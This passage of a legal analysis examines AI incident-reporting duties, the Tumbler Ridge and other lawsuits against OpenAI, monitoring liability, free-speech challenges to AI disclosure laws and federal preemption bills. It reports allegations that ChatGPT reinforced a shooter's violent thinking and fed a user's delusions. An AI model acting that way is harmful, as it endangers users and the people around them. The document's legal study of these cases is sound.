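The closest model for AI incident reporting may be the law on dangerous consumer products. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it gets information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard. In *United States v. Mirama Enterprises* (2004), customers had complained to the company, which traded as Aroma Housewares, that its juicers were bursting and throwing out pieces of plastic and metal. Some customers were hurt, but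 the company waited months to report the problem.

The federal appeals court upheld a $300,000 penalty. The judges considered what a reasonable company would have learned from the complaints, and it didn't matter that Aroma hadn't yet established what was wrong with the juicers. They also held that each juicer the company failed to report counted as a separate violation.

In *United States v. Spectrum Brands* (2019), an appeals court also held that the duty to report continues until the Commission has the information. The company had received many complaints about coffee pots whose handles broke, and argued that the government had sued too late. Under the ruling, a company that misses its deadline can't escape a penalty just by waiting.

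Unlike the AI statutes, the Commission's regulations specify whose knowledge counts. A company has the information once it reaches an employee who could be expected to understand its significance. The regulations presume that the information then reaches management within five working days. They normally allow ten more working days to investigate an unclear case and 24 hours to report.

A judge in New York or Illinois could sensibly apply the rule on employees, because those states' deadlines also depend on what a developer could reasonably believe. The investigation period of ten working days wouldn't transfer, because it is longer than the 72-hour deadline. Counting a violation for each unit would also suit AI poorly. SB 53 requires a report for each incident, so a state lawyer couldn't easily multiply the penalty by the number of people using the model.

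### The Tumbler Ridge suits

Judges may soon have to decide how much of this law applies to a chatbot. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports 41 suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman by survivors, victims' families, the provincial government and the school district. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is hearing them in federal court in San Francisco.

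Both sides agree that OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 because of violent content, and that she later opened a second one. They also agree that the company didn't tell the police about her before the shooting, and that Altman apologised publicly for this in April 2026.

The rest is mostly allegation. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs say an automated system flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". They say an internal safety team recommended telling the police and the company's leaders overruled the team. OpenAI replies that the conversations didn't meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk. The plaintiffs also claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Another executive, Jason Kwon, has called it "absolutely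 false" that Lehane took part.

British Columbia's complaint has eight counts, including negligence, and seeks the cost of a new school. The province also points out that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the policy made this optional. That permission weakens any excuse based on the user's privacy, but it doesn't create a duty to report.

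OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the duty in *Tarasoff* belongs to psychotherapists. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is an online service rather than a product, that the First Amendment protects its conversations, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The province and the school district say the full record contains more than 29,000 messages, so the weight of that last claim depends on which messages OpenAI counted.

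The comparison with a therapist is stronger than OpenAI suggests, but it may not be enough to establish a duty. Most online companies know nothing about a particular user's intentions, but if the allegations are true, OpenAI's staff had read this user's conversations and judged her dangerous, as a therapist might. However, they weren't treating her, and California's courts require a special relationship before they impose a duty to protect others. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the state's Supreme Court held that policy arguments can narrow such a duty but can't create one. *Thompson* is another obstacle if the messages didn't identify a victim.

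*Artiglio* weakens an argument based on OpenAI's safety reviews. Under that case, the company might be liable for applying its threshold carelessly, but not for choosing a high one, because it had undertaken only to review accounts and report those that met the threshold. *Paz* would also help OpenAI, since failing to call the police left the danger unchanged. Future plaintiffs may have a stronger argument, because OpenAI has since described a wider task. In Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*, a spokesperson said that the company had strengthened how it assesses and escalates threats of violence.

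The plaintiffs have a better argument if they can prove that ChatGPT made the danger worse. British Columbia alleges that the chatbot reinforced the shooter's violent thinking. A company generally has to take reasonable care in its own conduct, so this claim doesn't depend on a special relationship, and neither *Thompson* nor *Paz* would defeat it. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the conversations helped cause the attack.

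Corley has not yet ruled on any of these arguments. On 3 December she refused to keep most of the chat records secret, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She let the parties hide instructions for making weapons and one person's name, but rejected OpenAI's arguments based on the Canadian police investigation, privacy in British Columbia and a federal law on stored communications. Her order concerned the public's right to see court records, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had a duty to call the police.

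A Canadian court may have to decide the main question. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked in September for the cases to be heard in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. Corley has a hearing on 17 December, apparently on that request. If she grants it, *Tarasoff* would be at most a foreign example for Canadian judges to consider. OpenAI doesn't seem to have been a target of the criminal investigation. CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026) reports the police told a court in March that the company wasn't under investigation.

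### Other suits over what a chatbot's developer knew

A second federal judge in San Francisco, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, has commented on how a defendant's knowledge of risks affects claims that it failed to warn. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut, and suits in state and federal court blame ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. OpenAI asked Seeborg to halt the federal case because of the one in state court, and he refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling was procedural, but the Daily Journal reports that he observed that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and that these may differ between suicide and violence towards others.

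It isn't clear what a company "knows" when only its software has read a conversation. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, allege that ChatGPT was aware of four earlier attempts. Unlike the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, they don't allege that employees reviewed the user's account and recommended action. The first suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University avoids the question by challenging ChatGPT's design. The suit, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, says that ChatGPT "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat.

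OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the university cases, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and can't be a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It repeated the request in late November after the plaintiffs amended their claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In May 2025, another federal judge in Florida rejected a similar argument at an early stage of a case against Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide. She let product-liability claims proceed so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The case settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

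### Does monitoring more create more liability?

Some company lawyers advise clients not to monitor too closely, because a record of a warning can become a plaintiff's best evidence. The Tumbler Ridge cases give this advice some support, because the plaintiffs could not have made their most damaging allegation if OpenAI had never reviewed the account.

The advice doesn't hold equally well in every area of law:

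| Body of law | A company that doesn't look | A company that looks and ignores a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary undertakings | Usually has no duty | May be liable for carelessness within the task it took on |
| Warnings after a sale | May be liable for what it should have known | May be liable, with better evidence against it |
| Directors' oversight | Directors at risk if they made no effort at all | Directors at risk if they acted in bad faith |
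| Rule 10b-5(b) | Not liable for silence alone | Liable if it tells investors a half-truth |
| Consumer product reporting | Treated as knowing what due care would have revealed | Liable once the deadline passes |

Whether a company gains by monitoring depends partly on how well it acts on what it finds. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot company's users would commit ten attacks a year. If the company doesn't monitor them and each attack carries a 5 per cent chance of a $20 million judgment, its expected cost is $10 million. If it does monitor them and prevents eight attacks, its records might raise the chance of losing over each of the other two to 30 per cent. Its expected cost would then be $12 million, which is higher even though there were eight fewer attacks.

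Legislators can correct this with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it behaves in a specified way. If a safe harbour cut the chance of losing to 10 per cent for companies that reviewed threats carefully and in good faith, the expected cost in the example would fall to $4 million.

In 1991 a federal judge held that CompuServe, an early online service that didn't screen what it carried, wasn't liable for a defamatory publication. Four years later a New York judge held that its rival Prodigy could be liable for a user's message, largely because Prodigy did screen its bulletin boards. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services that remove offensive material in good faith. Courts haven't settled whether section 230 also protects answers written by a chatbot.

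Other safe harbours protect reporting more directly. Online services must report child sexual abuse material that they know about, and federal law largely shields them from suits over those reports, but the same law doesn't require them to search for the material. A company can report a product hazard while denying that the product is defective. SB 53's confidentiality and good-faith rules don't give a developer immunity from a negligence suit. A better law for threats by chatbot users would protect companies that make careful decisions about whether to call the police, but not companies that never review anything.

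Courts can treat a company that deliberately avoids learning a fact as if it knew that fact. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer for a patent opinion without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated this as wilful blindness, which requires a company to believe that a fact probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A weak monitoring system alone wouldn't make an AI developer wilfully blind.

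In a memorandum of 3 December 2026, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to ask whether a company's records permit a "reliable account" of what its people and its AI systems did. Prosecutors should also examine whether it was reasonable to choose zero data retention, under which the AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs (Robinson 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*). The department created no new duties in the memorandum and accepted that a good compliance programme can miss some misconduct. A hospital that chose zero retention to protect its patients' privacy, and kept its own log of what its AI agents did, would have a good justification, but a company that switched to it just after a complaint about one of its agents would find the choice much harder to defend.

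## Testing a disclosure law against free speech and federal preemption

A developer can challenge a state disclosure law under the First Amendment, which limits a state's power to make companies speak, or by arguing that federal law overrides it. Whether the law survives either challenge depends partly on how it defines what it covers.

### The free-speech test

A judge considers four questions:

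1. Does the law compel speech? A duty to publish a report does. A duty to lock up model weights regulates conduct.
2. Is the speech commercial? Advertising is the clearest case, but courts also include some information that helps buyers judge a product.
3. Is the required statement purely factual, uncontroversial and about the company's own goods or services?
4. Which standard of review follows from those answers?

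If the answers to the first three questions are yes, the disclosure duty need only be reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. If the speech is commercial but the statement is disputed, judges usually apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest without requiring much more speech than necessary. For non-commercial speech, they usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the narrowest workable means, and states rarely pass this test.

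The lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The US Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could require such ads to say that clients might owe these costs.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

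The reports at issue in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) are closer to AI safety reports. A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that this requirement compelled non-commercial opinions on contested subjects and probably failed strict scrutiny. It suggested that companies could instead disclose whether they moderated a category, without having to define it.

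### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI offered to the public to post high-level summaries of their training data. It has no compute or revenue threshold. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued over the law in December 2025. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, including a Fifth Amendment claim that the law takes the company's trade secrets.

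Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. Reason (2026) quotes his view that the summaries are commercial speech because they help the public decide whether to use a model. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he applied intermediate scrutiny and that xAI had described its trade secrets too generally to win its claim over them.

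xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The March ruling therefore remains the latest one known, and it decided only that xAI hadn't earned an early injunction.

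Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that the appeal could undermine other disclosure laws. The risk would be serious if the court held that facts about a model aren't commercial speech. A ruling on trade secrets would affect SB 53 less, because it lets developers redact them. Either way, the decision would bind federal trial courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois.

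### Three disclosures under the same test

| Disclosure | Commercial? | Factual and uncontroversial? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published compute figure for a model on sale | Probably | Yes | State probably wins |
| Confidential incident report | Doubtful, since no buyer reads it | Mostly | Standard unsettled, but state probably wins |
| Published opinion on catastrophic risk | Disputed | No | State could lose |

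The amount of compute used to train a model, such as 1.2 × 10^26 operations, is a fact about the company's own product, and a buyer could use it to compare models. The figure is an estimate, so the state should allow for a margin of error. The state's case for requiring public disclosure is weaker for a model that the company uses only internally, because there is no buyer to inform. The state would do better to collect the figure for those models confidentially.

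**The incident report.** *Zauderer* fits poorly here because the report goes to an official instead of a customer. But governments require many such reports, and a federal appeals court upheld one of these requirements in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011). An investment manager had objected to giving the Securities and Exchange Commission a list of its holdings, and the court stressed that the Commission was the only audience. Confidentiality doesn't guarantee that a requirement will be upheld, however. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists, partly because the state hardly used them in investigations. That case concerned freedom of association, but it gives a state good reason to use the incident reports it collects.

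**The opinion on risk.** SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. "The model answered 62 per cent of the questions on our virology test" is a fact. "The remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptable" is an opinion on a question that divides experts. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because the science was disputed. A developer could cite that case together with *X Corp.*

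California could reply that it doesn't dictate the company's conclusion, and that a safety assessment of a product is very different from an opinion on hate speech. That is a good argument, but a legislature could avoid much of the dispute by requiring developers to publish their tests, results and thresholds, and to send their overall judgment to the regulator confidentially. Lawfare makes the general point that drafting choices matter more in these cases than many policymakers assume.

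### How coverage affects the free-speech case

A narrow coverage definition usually helps the state defend the law. If a law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it burdens few speakers, and the state can argue that it chose the models most likely to be dangerous. The $500 million revenue threshold likewise limits the longest reports to companies that can afford to write them.

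But a definition can be too narrow for its stated purpose. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court criticised a second notice partly because it applied to an oddly small group of speakers. A developer could point out that SB 53 probably wouldn't cover a dangerous biology model, or that two companies with identical models have different duties because one has a high-revenue parent company. The state can defend the revenue threshold as a way to limit compliance costs. That should be enough under the lenient standard, but such gaps could invalidate the law under strict scrutiny.

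AB 2013, by contrast, has wide coverage. This suits a law meant to let consumers compare products, because rivals must all publish, but it also gives small developers a better argument that the duty to publish is unduly burdensome.

### What an executive order can do

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. Congress can state in the statute that it overrides state law, or a court can find that the two conflict. Federal agencies can also override state law through regulations if Congress has given them the authority, but a president's order to executive branch officials can't do so by itself.

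Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 therefore relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband funds. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law impliedly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed that law. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law, which courts don't have to accept.

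Informal pressure has sometimes worked faster. In February the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill with the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the state Senate. Its sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

### The Colorado case

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as when a hiring tool unfairly rejects applicants of one race. xAI sued in April 2026 to block the law, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) calls this the department's first intervention against a state AI law.

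The Justice Department argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not that federal law preempted it. It said the Act did this by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled on those arguments. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) gives January 2027 as the replacement's effective date.

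The case changed Colorado's law but set no precedent on whether the Act was constitutional. The legal theory in the case would also be hard to use against SB 53, which requires reports on catastrophic risk and doesn't ask developers to equalise outcomes between groups. The department would need another ground to challenge SB 53, such as free speech or the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce. The interstate commerce argument became harder to make after *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from other states.

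In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In the autumn the department merged its AI task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, as ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports. Neither the Colorado nor the Minnesota case concerns a frontier model law.

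### Coverage tests in the federal proposals

| Proposal | Models | Companies | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June 2026 | Largely the state definition | Large developers: over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year | Three-year bar on many rules for model development |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as introduced in July | Above 10^26 operations | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Permanent bar in three subject areas |
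| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Depends on the bill Congress writes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Over $100 million in training compute at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | Sponsor opposes making federal standards a ceiling |

The revenue figure for the House draft comes from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft, unlike the state laws, also set a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers. Quartz (2026) describes Anthropic's test. The figures for H.R. 9917 come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

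Suppose two companies have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The first earned $600 million last year, all from AI, and has spent $700 million on AI over three years. The second, funded by investors, has earned $100 million over three years and spent $3 billion on AI, including $1.5 billion on research last year. Only the first is a large developer under the state laws and the House draft, and only the second is one under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's test covers both because a company can qualify through either revenue or spending.

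The Kill Switch Act's definitions leave out the event that inspired it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers systems offered to third parties, but the attack involved an unreleased model. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack began in a test.

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. This would displace most of the duties in the three state laws, including frameworks, the risk parts of transparency reports, incident reports and the Illinois audit. It would probably displace New York's registration requirement too, because the audit provision mentions registration,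 though the state could argue that a list of owners has little to do with reducing catastrophic risk.

California could argue that SB 53 isn't "new" because it was in force before the federal Act. But the ban on enforcing state rules suggests that Congress meant to include existing ones, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three state laws as targets. Judges can use a sponsor's summary to help interpret a statute, but they start with the text.

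Other state law would survive. The bill preserves generally applicable laws, so it shouldn't block ordinary negligence claims or the Unfair Competition Law claim in California's suit against OpenAI. Whistleblower protections fall outside the three areas. AB 2013 probably does too, because its data summaries don't relate to catastrophic risk. The June draft was broader. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Trahan's office said the draft would preempt AB 2013. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could also displace the three frontier laws.

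The FRONTIER Act's federal duties would improve on the state laws in one important way. The Act defines an incident to include any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if no injury results. If OpenAI's models were above the compute threshold, the Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have been reportable within 72 hours.

Its coverage rules have several weaknesses:

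- **The bar on state law is wider than the federal duties.** The duties apply above 10^26 operations, but the bar protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size. A state couldn't require a catastrophic-risk report on a small biology model, and no federal report would replace it. The bar would probably also prevent a state register of large training runs.
- **Officials can only raise the thresholds.** They must consider more efficient training methods, but the bill gives them no power to lower the compute line in response.
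- **The definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary".** Read literally, it omits a parent that owns a developer directly. State laws include direct and indirect control.
- **Preemption comes before some of the replacements.** Section 9 has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and officials would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that the preemption never expires.

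### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she hadn't released the full text.

Somebody would have to decide which law is more protective, and the answer could differ by company. California's 15-day incident deadline is plainly weaker than 72 hours. The Illinois audit is harder to compare, assuming the revised bill keeps the original spending test. Only Illinois would require an audit of the first company in the example, because that company spends too little to be a large developer under the federal bill. The second company would need an audit under the federal bill but not under Illinois law. A workable floor would require comparing the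 laws duty by duty, including their coverage tests.

Industry groups want one national rule. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA warns that states could adopt different definitions of AI products. That is a reasonable concern about AI law in general, but a weaker argument for displacing the three frontier laws, because their thresholds already match.

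Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that H.R. 9925 was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Developers therefore can't rely on a federal bill to excuse them from SB 53 now, or from the New York and Illinois duties that begin on 1 January.
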